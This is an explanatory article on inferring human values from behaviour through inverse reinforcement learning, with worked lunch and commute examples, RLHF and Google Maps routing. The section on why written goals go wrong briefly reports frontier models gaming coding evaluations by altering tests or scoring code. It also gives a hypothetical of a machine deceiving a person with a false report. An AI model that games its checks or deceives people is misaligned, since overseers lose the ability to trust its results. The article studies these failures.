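# Learning human values from observed behaviour: how the inference works and where it fails

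## The idea of learning values instead of writing them down

Value learning is an approach to AI in which a machine estimates what people want from evidence about them, then acts on the estimate. Most of the evidence is behaviour, such as what a person chose, when, and from which options. The usual alternative is for programmers to write the goal themselves, as a formula or a score for the machine to maximise. AI safety researchers became interested in value learning largely because written goals can differ from what the programmers meant in ways nobody notices until a machine has pursued them.

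The technical problem arose outside work on safety. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked how to infer a reward function, a numerical score representing what someone wants, from observed behaviour. They had two uses in mind: building machines that learn a skill from an expert, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is related to the study of revealed preference in economics and psychology, which infers people's preferences from their choices. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), work on preferences has typically dealt with single decisions, while IRL deals with long sequences of them. In IRL, the person whose behaviour is observed is called the demonstrator, and the machine that estimates the reward function is called the learner.

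### Why a written goal goes wrong

Most people take the aim of the video game CoastRunners to be finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game's score instead rises when the boat hits targets along the route. *Faulty reward functions* describes how researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the game by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that raise its score. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and collect a high score without completing the course.

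The training worked correctly, and the agent maximised exactly the quantity that the researchers gave it. The researchers wrongly assumed that high scores and finished races go together. That assumption is reasonable for players who are trying to race, but it is false for a program that searches the whole game for points.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a general account of such failures. A written goal includes some features of the world and omits others, and a machine that optimises hard for the included features will often drive the omitted ones to extremes. Soares illustrates this with Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build a machine that brings about as much recognised happiness as it can. In ordinary life, nearly everything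 that looks like a happy human is about two metres tall and matters morally, so nobody thinks to include size or moral worth in the goal. But the machine would get the highest count of happy-looking figures by making vast numbers of small, cheap animatronic dolls. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Soares argues that each restriction added to the goal rules out only one method, and the machine goes on maximising the same count by the closest alternative still allowed. If the goal is changed to require real humans, the machine might drug them, and if drugs are then forbidden, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly.

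Current systems give this argument some support. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that raised their scores on programming tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code. A written prohibition does not reliably stop this. In a comparison of prompts in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate of such exploits was 80% with the original wording and 95% when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

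Soares goes further and concludes that specifying human values by hand is "difficult if not impossible". This conclusion depends on Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that human values have many components and getting even one wrong could destroy nearly everything worth having. Soares assumes this claim without defending it. Even if a reader doubts it, the boat race is enough to support the weaker claim that a powerful search can satisfy a written goal without fulfilling the intention behind it.

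### The proposal to learn the goal

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) objected that a reinforcement learning agent has the goal of maximising its expected reward, which no human goal matches. Dewey proposed building "value learners" instead. A value learner starts without knowing its utility function, the numerical ranking of outcomes it is to pursue, and it learns and maximises that function as evidence comes in. The proposal requires the designers to specify what counts as evidence about the function. They must therefore still write by hand the rule that connects observations to values, and an error in that rule can spoil every estimate the machine makes.

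Soares named this the value learning problem, a term researchers still use, for instance in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The problem is how to build a machine that both knows what people value and acts on that knowledge. Suppose someone tells a superintelligent machine to cure cancer without harming the patient. The instruction does not rule out stealing resources, kidnapping people for experiments, or covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories. To carry out even this simple task safely, the machine would need detailed knowledge of what people do and do not value. It would also need a motive to act on that knowledge. Soares points out that humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. A machine could likewise understand its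 makers' intentions perfectly and have no motive to follow them.

Soares bases his optimism on an analogy with cat recognition. Nobody can write down a formal criterion for spotting a cat in a video, but programmers can train a system to do it. Perhaps a machine could learn to recognise good outcomes in the same way, from examples that people have labelled good or bad. But whoever chooses the examples may leave out cases that seem too obvious to include. If the training set is full of happy people but has no animatronic dolls labelled worthless, for example, training won't make the system value such dolls any less.

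A machine that models the people themselves would depend less on a perfect set of examples, and Soares counts IRL as one way to build such a machine. But Soares was not satisfied with the existing versions, and gives the example of a person whose friend must go into hiding. The machine can either take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on improving the person's life, and report that the friend is safe. If the person trusts the report, everything they see looks better under the lie. Most people would still not want it, because they care about the friend, not the report. An account of values in terms of observations alone cannot represent that difference.

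### Running a decision backwards

To state the inference exactly, researchers describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP includes the states the world can be in and the actions available. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a) scores each action in each state. A discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it arrives one step later and 8.1 if two steps later.

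A policy, written π(a | s), is the probability of each action a in each state s. It fully describes what a person does, but not why. An observer with unlimited time would learn the whole policy from watching the person, but nothing more.

Something has to connect what a person wants with what the person does. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it the planner. A planner p takes in a reward function and puts out a policy:

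p(R) = π

The planner contains the person's competence and also every bias, lapse and false belief. False beliefs matter a good deal because they can lead people with different desires to take the same action. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna.

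In this equation, a person's values, beliefs and planning produce their actions. The learner sees only the actions and has to infer the values, which makes value learning an inverse problem. The learner knows neither R nor p, so in practice it assumes a planner, which serves as its behaviour model. The simplest behaviour model, used in Ng and Russell's paper, assumes that the demonstrator always chooses optimally; others allow for random mistakes. Every method for estimating R from actions needs some such assumption, and Mindermann and Armstrong proved that observation alone cannot supply it.

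### Copying a person and recovering what the person wants

A machine could avoid this difficulty through imitation learning, which is good enough for many tasks. The machine estimates the demonstrator's policy and reproduces it, without having to infer what the person wanted or which of their actions were mistakes.

Copying behaviour stops being enough when the options change. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that only copied her choices would serve vegetables either way. A helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, and look for a healthier ice cream if she is eating them for her health. Copying her choices could not lead to that ice cream,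 because it appears nowhere in the record of them.

In MDPs generally, a policy learned in one setting has no entry for a state that never came up there. If a reward function covers the new state, we can combine it with the new transition probabilities to compute a new policy. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

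It is hard to learn values that cover a new state, though, because people care about far more than they ever get to demonstrate. De Font-Reaulx, for example, values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. A table of scores for only the situations a learner has seen would transfer no better than a copied policy. Statistics about other people can fill some gaps, as when Spotify predicts whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band, but they can't help with an outcome that has no precedent, such as a new kind of catastrophe. De Font-Reaulx suggests inferring values from other values. Anyone can guess that a stranger would object to the scorpion, because the stranger presumably values being healthy and uninjured. It is therefore important to learn why a person values something as well as how much. If a learner sees someone get a flu vaccination and concludes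 that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, it has missed the more useful fact that the person wants to avoid flu.

Copying also limits performance. Rohin Shah notes in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) that imitation can at best match the human it imitates, while a machine that has learned the goal can look for better ways to reach it. In the discussion below the post, Shah adds that to do better than people, the machine needs a good model of the mistakes they make. Otherwise it cannot distinguish a poor attempt at one goal from a good attempt at another.

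In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Shah observes that a supervisor can often judge a performance she could not give herself, so a machine trained on her judgements may outperform her. Inferring a reward can also help on familiar tasks. In an example from one reply to that post, a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the machine can predict the details of X but not of Y. A machine that copies the person will attempt Y half the time and botch it, while one that has inferred a reward can determine that X earns an acceptable reward and do only X.

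### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015) describes a spectrum of how much a machine might learn about a person's values. At the ambitious end, the machine learns what the person wants over the very long term, well enough to carry on if the person died tomorrow, or to rebuild the right sort of civilisation if humanity disappeared. At the narrow end, it learns short-term goals, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or fixing a particular bug without causing new ones. A narrow learner may correct slips that the person would recognise as slips, but it does not override the person's short-term goals for the sake of some deeper purpose.

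Christiano thought the ambitious project was very hard because it needs answers in areas where people are unsure and contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. Christiano also doubted that a single "what I want" exists in many of these cases. Shah sets the practical obstacles aside to see which problems remain, and treats ambitious value learning as a way to define the right behaviour given unlimited computing power and data. That data includes how a person would act in any simulated world, with false memories of having lived there. One commenter objected that someone with a different past would be a different person with different values. Shah conceded that, if this is right, the problem affects not just value learning but any plan for a machine that maximises a person's true utility function.

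Narrow value learning is closer to what engineers already do. Shah says it covers nearly all work on learning preferences, including most IRL, and that it comes in degrees. A system that learns what food someone likes is very narrow, while one that learns the person's life goals is much less so. One worry is that a sufficiently intelligent machine will make long-term plans far better than any human's, and narrow goals give it no standard for judging them. Christiano replies that narrow goals may cover more than they seem to, since they include "stay in effective control of the AI systems I use" and "understand better what I want". A machine that served those two goals well could leave the deep questions to the people they concern. Christiano admitted that the relationship between narrow learning and the control of superintelligent systems was not well understood.

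The choice affects how much harm an error does. Marklund and colleagues expect any reward function for a complex environment to be somewhat wrong, whether people wrote it or a machine inferred it. MIRI recounts a mild case from OpenAI, where a reward model (a learned score for a system's outputs) favoured text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the systems trained on it began to mention them too. In a chatbot, this is a nuisance its makers can find and fix. An ambitious value learner would apply its estimate to situations unlike any in its data, where people might have no independent way to notice a similar error.

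### A hundred lunches

A small example raises most of the difficulties in the inference. A canteen sells only a pastry and a salad at lunchtime. Over 100 lunches, an observer records one worker taking the pastry 80 times and the salad 20 times, and tries to infer from this what the worker values.

In MDP terms, the observer sees one state (the worker at the counter) and two actions (choosing the pastry or the salad). From the record, the observer estimates a policy that chooses the pastry with probability of about 0.8 and the salad with about 0.2. The observer wants to know the reward function, but cannot see the planner that turned it into those choices.

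The worker may prefer pastries and sometimes take a salad through inattention. Or the worker may want exactly this mixture. Perhaps the worker has resolved to eat well but gives in to temptation four days out of five, in which case the 20 salads are the better guide to what the worker wants. Or the salad may often sell out before the worker arrives, which an observer who has only the list of purchases wouldn't know. The worker might even believe, wrongly, that the salad is more fattening than the pastry.

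A machine could order the worker's usual lunch by copying the proportions, without explaining the worker's choices, but it would have to settle on an explanation to decide whether to add a third dish or move the pastries out of sight.

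## How a reward function is estimated from actions

The canteen's record of 80 pastries and 20 salads can yield a number for how much more the worker wants the pastry, provided the observer assumes something about how wanting leads to choosing. Most IRL methods reach that number in five steps:

1. Choose a set of candidate reward functions.
2. Assume a behaviour model.
3. Solve the forward problem for each candidate, which means working out how a person with that reward function would act.
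4. Compare the predicted actions with the recorded ones.
5. Update the estimate towards the candidates that predicted best.

### Three guesses about lunch

Suppose the observer considers only three possibilities: the worker values the pastry exactly as much as the salad, 1 unit more, or 3 units more. These units mean nothing until a behaviour model connects them to choices. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions more often but not always:

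π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here π(a | s) is the policy, and Q(s, a) is the action's value, which includes the immediate reward and whatever the action leads to later. The denominator adds up the same exponential for every available action b, so that the probabilities sum to 1. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person picks the best action almost every time.

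If lunch affects nothing later, Q is simply the reward, and only the pastry's advantage over the salad matters. With β = 1, a worker who values both equally would take the pastry on 50% of days. An advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. That solves the forward problem. The observer can now compare the predictions with the record using Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

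D is the recorded data and R is a candidate reward function. The prior, P(R), is the probability the observer gave R before seeing any lunches. The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability of the record if R is correct. The observer calculates it by multiplying the probabilities that the behaviour model assigns to each recorded choice. P(D) is the same for every candidate and only makes the results sum to 1. The posterior, P(R | D), is the probability the observer gives R after seeing the record.

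Say the observer starts with equal priors, and the worker took eight pastries in the first ten lunches.

| Pastry's advantage | Predicted share of pastries | Posterior after 10 lunches | Posterior after 100 lunches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 73% | 70% | over 99.999% |
| 3 | 95% | 18% | under 0.001% |

After 100 lunches the observer is practically certain that the advantage is 1. But the observer never considered an advantage of 1.39, which would make the record 3.6 times as probable as an advantage of 1 does. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so a posterior near 100% can mean only that the other candidates fit the record worse.

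The remedy in this case is to let the advantage take any value. The best fit is the one whose predicted share equals the observed share, and with β = 1 that is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

The standard error is 1 / √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.25, so a 95% range runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. After 10,000 lunches in the same proportion, the estimate would still be 1.39, with a standard error of 0.025.

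The observer picked β = 1 for convenience, though. With β = 2, the same record gives an advantage of 0.69, half as much, and the prediction is still exactly 80% pastries. The observer therefore can't distinguish a worker who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares less and chooses carefully. Only the product of β and the reward can be estimated from the lunches, and observing more lunches only makes that estimate more precise.

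### Decisions with consequences

Few decisions are as self-contained as this lunch. A driver who turns left is choosing a street and also every route that starts there. To predict the turn, the learner needs the full value of each action:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The first term is the immediate reward. The sum is the average value V(s′) over the possible next states s′, and γ discounts it by one step. For a person who always acts optimally, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) in state s. The resulting Bellman equation defines values in terms of other values, so a computer typically solves it by starting from a guess and recalculating until the values stop changing much.

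The learner may have to do this again for every candidate reward function, and this repetition accounts for most of the computation in IRL. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains how quickly the computation grows. If a situation has d continuous variables and the learner divides each into N levels, there are N to the power d states. Ten variables with ten levels each give ten billion states.

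Ng and Russell's assumption of a perfectly optimal demonstrator, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turns the estimation into a set of constraints. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives them for rewards that depend only on the state. If the demonstrator takes action a* in state s, then for every alternative a:

Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

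In words, the observed action must lead to a future at least as good as any alternative would. Once the policy is known, V is a linear function of the rewards, so standard linear programming can find rewards that satisfy all the constraints. Many rewards do, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule of thumb that favours the rewards under which the observed policy beats its rivals by as much as possible. This produces an answer, but nothing in the observed behaviour supports the rule used to choose it.

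Assuming perfect optimality also gives an implausible result in the canteen example. Someone who always picks the best option would take both dishes only if they were equally good, so a worker who chose 99 pastries and one salad would have to be indifferent between them.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use demonstrations without settling which reward is correct. They were thinking of tasks like highway driving, where a good driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and much else, and could not say exactly how. Their reward function is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The vector φ(s) lists the features of state s, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane, and w holds the unknown weights. A policy then has expected feature totals

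μ(π) = E[Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t)]

which count how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is just w · μ(π). Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same value whatever the weights are.

The learner starts with a random policy. It finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to its list. It repeats these steps until no weights give the demonstrator more than a small margin ε. A mixture of the policies on the list then performs within ε of the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights found need not be the demonstrator's own.

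This may be enough for a machine that only has to drive. However, the guarantee assumes that the features include everything the driver cares about. If they leave something out, the loss can grow in proportion to how much the missing part matters. The method is less satisfying for value learning, because it performs well without having to find out what the person values.

### Allowing for mistakes

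*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) allows for an imperfect demonstrator and infers a posterior distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. It combines the Boltzmann formula with Bayes' rule, as in the lunch table, and applies the result to long sequences of decisions. In one of the paper's small examples, a person keeps returning to a certain state. There are at least three reasonable explanations, because the reward could be in that state or in either of two states it can lead to.

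The estimate also depends on the choice of prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner that doesn't know what to expect. They suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter, and one that favours a few high rewards and many low ones for tasks with a goal. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method amounts to picking the most probable reward function under a particular prior of the near-zero kind, when the demonstrator is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy. Ng and Russell's older rule of thumb therefore already contained an assumption about people's rewards.

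Nobody can list every possible reward function, so the learner takes a random walk through them. At each step it proposes a small change to one state's reward, calculates the effect on the Q values, and accepts or rejects the change so that it visits more probable reward functions more often. The average of the visited functions approximates the posterior mean. To save time, the learner keeps the best policy from the last step and updates it only if the change has made it suboptimal. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made the calculation at each step much simpler, which allowed this kind of sampling to work in continuous state spaces for the first time.

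Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, placed the randomness in whole paths instead of single actions. If every action has a predictable result, the probability of a path ζ is

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z

where f_ζ counts the features along the path, θ holds the reward weights, and Z adds up the exponentials for all possible paths. The name comes from a principle in statistics. Many probability distributions over paths match the demonstrator's average feature counts, and this one is the most spread out (it has the highest entropy), so it adds no preference that the counts do not require.

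To update the weights, the learner takes each feature and subtracts the count its current weights predict from the count it observed. It raises the feature's weight if the result is positive and lowers it if the result is negative. If taxi drivers cover 60 miles of motorway where the current weights predict 50, the weight on motorway miles goes up. Learning stops when the counts match, which is the condition Abbeel and Ng used.

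Ziebart and colleagues estimated a reward function from the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. Their road network had more than 300,000 segments, and they described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under their method shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, and 52.98% of the drivers' routes matched the prediction for at least 90% of their length. Predicting the fastest route scored 72.38% and 43.12% on the same measures. The learned rewards clearly improved the predictions, though travel time alone already explained most of what the drivers did.

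Later work by Ziebart and others extended the approach properly to actions with uncertain results. There the person's values satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(β [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)])

The expression in square brackets is still Q(s, a), but a logarithm of summed exponentials replaces the maximum. When β is large, the result is close to the value of the best action. When β is smaller, the other actions count too, and having more of them raises the value of the state. For example, with β = 1, two actions worth 5 each give a state worth 5 + ln 2 ≈ 5.69.

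The choice between the ordinary and soft Bellman equations affects what the learner predicts. For example, a driver might have three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road out of A and then fork. Ramachandran and Amir's learner uses the ordinary Bellman equation for Q, so the two roads out of A have equal value. It predicts that the driver will take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Under the soft equation with β = 1, the shared road is worth ln 2 more because two routes lead from it. The learner then predicts that the driver will take the shared road two-thirds of the time, so each route is taken a third of the time.

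Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a defect because they think equally rewarding routes should be equally likely. But giving each route a probability of one third also seems wrong if two of them differ only in which side of a roundabout they take. On the Pittsburgh trips, the action-by-action model matched 77.30% of the distance, about 1.5 percentage points less than the model that makes equally rewarding routes equally likely, so the data did not distinguish much between the two assumptions.

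### The same equations in economics

Economists used this kind of model before IRL researchers did. In 1987 John Rust published a model of engine replacement in which a decision maker weighs costs now against costs later, and the choice probabilities have the same exponential form. It extended Daniel McFadden's work from the 1970s on single choices. The field that grew from it, dynamic discrete choice, developed separately from IRL. In a later paper, Rawat and John Rust show that the field's standard model and maximum-entropy IRL use the same soft Bellman equation and choice formula.

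Economists wanted these estimates for forecasting. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past data can't show directly what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that estimated what Danish car owners want and then simulated their behaviour under other tax rates. Value learners likewise prefer a reward function to a copied policy because it can still be used when conditions change.

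The two fields disagree about where the randomness comes from. In Rust's model, people make no mistakes. Each action's reward has an extra part, ε(a), which the person knows and the observer does not. For example, the worker may have slept badly or had a big breakfast. Each day the worker takes the option with the highest total, and the choices look random only because the observer can't see ε. If these hidden parts vary independently according to a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with a spread set by 1/β, the Boltzmann formula follows exactly.

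Machine learning researchers usually start from noisy choice instead. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person aims for the best action and sometimes misses. Maximum-entropy methods can also be interpreted as giving the person a bonus for acting unpredictably. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. That seems a fair objection to the bonus as a description of people, but the bonus can still be useful for calculation.

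The model fits the record equally well whether the 20 salads were slips or what the worker really wanted on those days, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the worker. Suppose the salad's reward is 0, the pastry's is 1.39 and β = 1, and the canteen stops selling salad. If the salads were slips, the worker is better off, because the average reward per lunch rises from 1.11 (80% of 1.39) to 1.39. If the worker really wanted salad on those days, the change does harm, because the value of choosing freely each day falls from ln(exp(1.39) + exp(0)) = 1.61 to 1.39.

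### Neural networks and simpler estimation

In early methods, researchers chose the features themselves. From about 2016, they used neural networks to learn them, and looked for ways to avoid solving the forward problem completely at every update. Rawat and Rust describe how Guided Cost Learning (2016) improves its policy for only a few rounds before each change to the reward, then reweights sample paths to correct for stopping early.

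Generative adversarial imitation learning, also from 2016, trains two networks against each other. One learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, and the other controls the learner and is trained to make its actions harder to distinguish. The method needs no explicit model of the environment, but the score it learns is tied to the training environment. A 2018 successor, adversarial IRL, tries to separate what the demonstrator finds rewarding from what is merely useful in that environment. In one test, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. The ant trained with the 2016 method failed completely, while the reward from adversarial IRL allowed it to develop a new crawling gait. The proof that this separation works applies only when the environment has no randomness and the reward does not depend on the action, and Rawat and Rust point out that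 economic applications rarely meet those conditions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) returns to simpler tools, starting with an ordinary classifier trained to predict the action from the state. For the lunches, the classifier would learn probabilities of 0.8 for the pastry and 0.2 for the salad, with logarithms of −0.22 and −1.61. The researcher then has to fix a reference point, for example by setting the salad's reward to 0. Subtracting the salad's logarithm from the pastry's gives the pastry a reward of 1.39 again.

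With sequences of decisions, the logarithms of the action probabilities also reflect what each action leads to later. The method estimates that part by regression, fitting a function that satisfies a Bellman equation for one fixed policy. This is much easier than repeatedly solving the forward problem because it doesn't require searching for the best action. Economists have used a version of the idea since 1993, and the new work extends it to large or continuous sets of actions. In its experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier neural-network version and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew.

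The reference point is an assumption, and Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong one gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Sometimes there is a natural choice. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serial fiction online. Readers can always stop, and the researchers could plausibly set the reward for stopping to zero. They then used a neural network to estimate from each episode's text how rewarding it was, and used the estimates to work out which episodes a publisher should charge for.

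Other current work changes the form of the candidate reward functions. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a separate reward function for each named value and gives each person a set of weights for how much they care about each one. Two people can then agree about what counts as safe but differ in how much they care about safety. One of its simulated tests involved choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The values were often correlated in that test, which made the weights harder to learn.

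### Choosing between two answers

Developers of language models use the Boltzmann formula too, mostly without calling it IRL. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward function to the choices, assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This is the formula for the lunches, with answers in place of dishes. If raters prefer A in 80 comparisons out of 100 and β = 1, A's estimated advantage is 1.39. Only differences between rewards appear in the formula, and once again β and the reward cannot be told apart.

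A comparison like this is a single decision, so the learner has no forward problem to solve. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, use the same simplification to recover the reward that shaped a model already trained with human feedback. They pair answers from the model before and after that training, and treat the later answer as the preferred one. Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally, because those narrow down the possible rewards most. When they used the recovered rewards to train language models to be less toxic, the results were better than with rewards from standard IRL.

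### Routes on Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL estimates what people want from a route. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million recorded trips over a road network with 200 million states. Travellers never told the system how they weigh traffic against hills, distance or scenery, so the model had to infer the weights from the routes they took.

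*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality over the existing system, where quality means how often the suggested route exactly matches the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. An exact match is a strict test, since one different street counts as a failure, and the older system was a well-tuned combination of travel time and hand-written penalties. The trips came from people with navigation switched on, so some of them were probably following the older system's suggestions, which, if anything, would make that system look better than it was.

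The main obstacle was having to solve a planning problem at every update. The team's algorithm models the driver's choices as noisy only for the first stretch of each trip and assumes the driver takes the best route after that. It becomes Ramachandran and Amir's behaviour model if the stretch is a single step, and maximum-entropy IRL if the stretch has no limit. An intermediate length was more accurate than either and 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL.

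However, the behaviour model improved accuracy only slightly. In a trial on a few metropolitan areas, all three versions used the same detailed reward model and matched between 49.9% and 50.3% of driving routes. Giving the team's own algorithm a simple reward model instead cut its score to 45.5%. For predicting routes, a richer set of candidate rewards mattered far more than the exact account of how drivers err. Because the three versions performed so similarly, accurate prediction is little evidence of which account of the drivers is right.

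A learned reward can offset a mistake in the data without reflecting what drivers enjoy. Google's map data marked a road in Nottingham as private property because it has a large gate, so the older system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and local drivers went straight through. IRL learned to recommend the road by placing a large positive reward on the gated segment, which cancelled the mistake in the map. If someone later corrected the map but kept the reward, the system could start sending drivers out of their way to use that road.

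## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

The reward on the gated road in Nottingham was odd because it compensated for an error in the map. A learner can infer equally odd rewards even when its map is perfect. Suppose it knows exactly how the demonstrator chooses, including β and γ, and what the demonstrator believes each action will do, and has watched long enough to know the whole policy. Real learners rarely know the beliefs or the planner. Even with all this knowledge, many reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, and more observation of the same kind can't separate them. Researchers call this partial identifiability.

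### One missing number per state

With 10 states and 4 actions in each, a reward function R(s, a) consists of 40 numbers. The policy consists of 40 probabilities, but the four in each state must add up to 1, so only 30 are free. The learner therefore has 30 known quantities from which to infer 40 unknowns, one too few in each state.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make this count in general form and work out what the missing numbers are. They assume the soft Bellman equation, under which the policy satisfies

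π(a | s) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

Taking logarithms and writing out Q(s, a) gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The learner knows everything on the right-hand side of the formula except V, and Cao and colleagues proved that V can be anything. For any choice of 10 numbers, one for each state, the formula returns exactly one reward function that has those numbers as its values and produces the observed policy. This happens because the person's choices depend only on each action's value, which combines what they get now with what they expect later.

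Now take two reward functions that fit the same policy, R₁ with values V₁ and R₂ with values V₂. Subtracting one formula from the other removes the policy term. With h = V₁ − V₂, what remains is

R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

This change is called potential-based shaping, and h is the potential. Ng and colleagues described it in 1999 as a way to alter a reward function without altering the best policy. Economists found the same ambiguity in their own models, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

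When a person moves from state s₀ to s₁, shaping adds γh(s₁) − h(s₀) to their total reward. Moving from s₁ to s₂ adds γh(s₂) − h(s₁), which after one step of discounting is γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁). The two γh(s₁) terms cancel, and the same thing happens at every later step, until only −h(s₀) is left. Every plan that starts in s₀ loses this same amount, so shaping gives the person no reason to change plans.

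Some of this ambiguity is harmless, but the rest can do real damage. If h is the same in every state, shaping adds a constant to all the rewards, which makes no difference to someone whose rewards continue forever whatever they do. If β is unknown, so is the scale of the rewards, as in the canteen example. But doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the scale matters mainly when a machine weighs one person's wants against another's.

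### The road to the office

A person at home can rest or go to the office, and at the office they can stay or go home. Under the true reward function, resting at home earns 1 per step and everything else earns 0, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A learner watching this person could infer either the true reward function or the one produced by a potential of 10 at the office and 0 at home. The values below assume that the person acts optimally afterwards.

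| Action | True reward | Learned reward | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest at home | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Go to the office | 0 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Stay at the office | 0 | −1 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Go home from the office | 0 | −10 | 9 | −1 |

The learned reward is 9 for going to the office and 1 for resting. Later penalties cancel the 9, because the person then gets either a penalty of 10 for going home, which is worth 9 when discounted back one step, or a penalty of 1 for every step spent at the office. The total value of going is therefore still 8.1, compared with 10 for resting, so the person still rests. At the office, the values of staying and going home are both 10 lower than under the true reward, so the choice there is also unchanged.

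Then the road closes, and anyone who tries to go to the office stays at home. The learner keeps its reward function and computes a new policy. Under that function, trying to go now gives a reward of 9 per step with no later penalty to offset it, while resting gives 1. A machine acting on this estimate would send the person to the closed road forever, because the estimated total reward is 90, compared with 10 for resting. The person's actual reward would be zero. Any potential above about 1.1 at the office would have had the same result.

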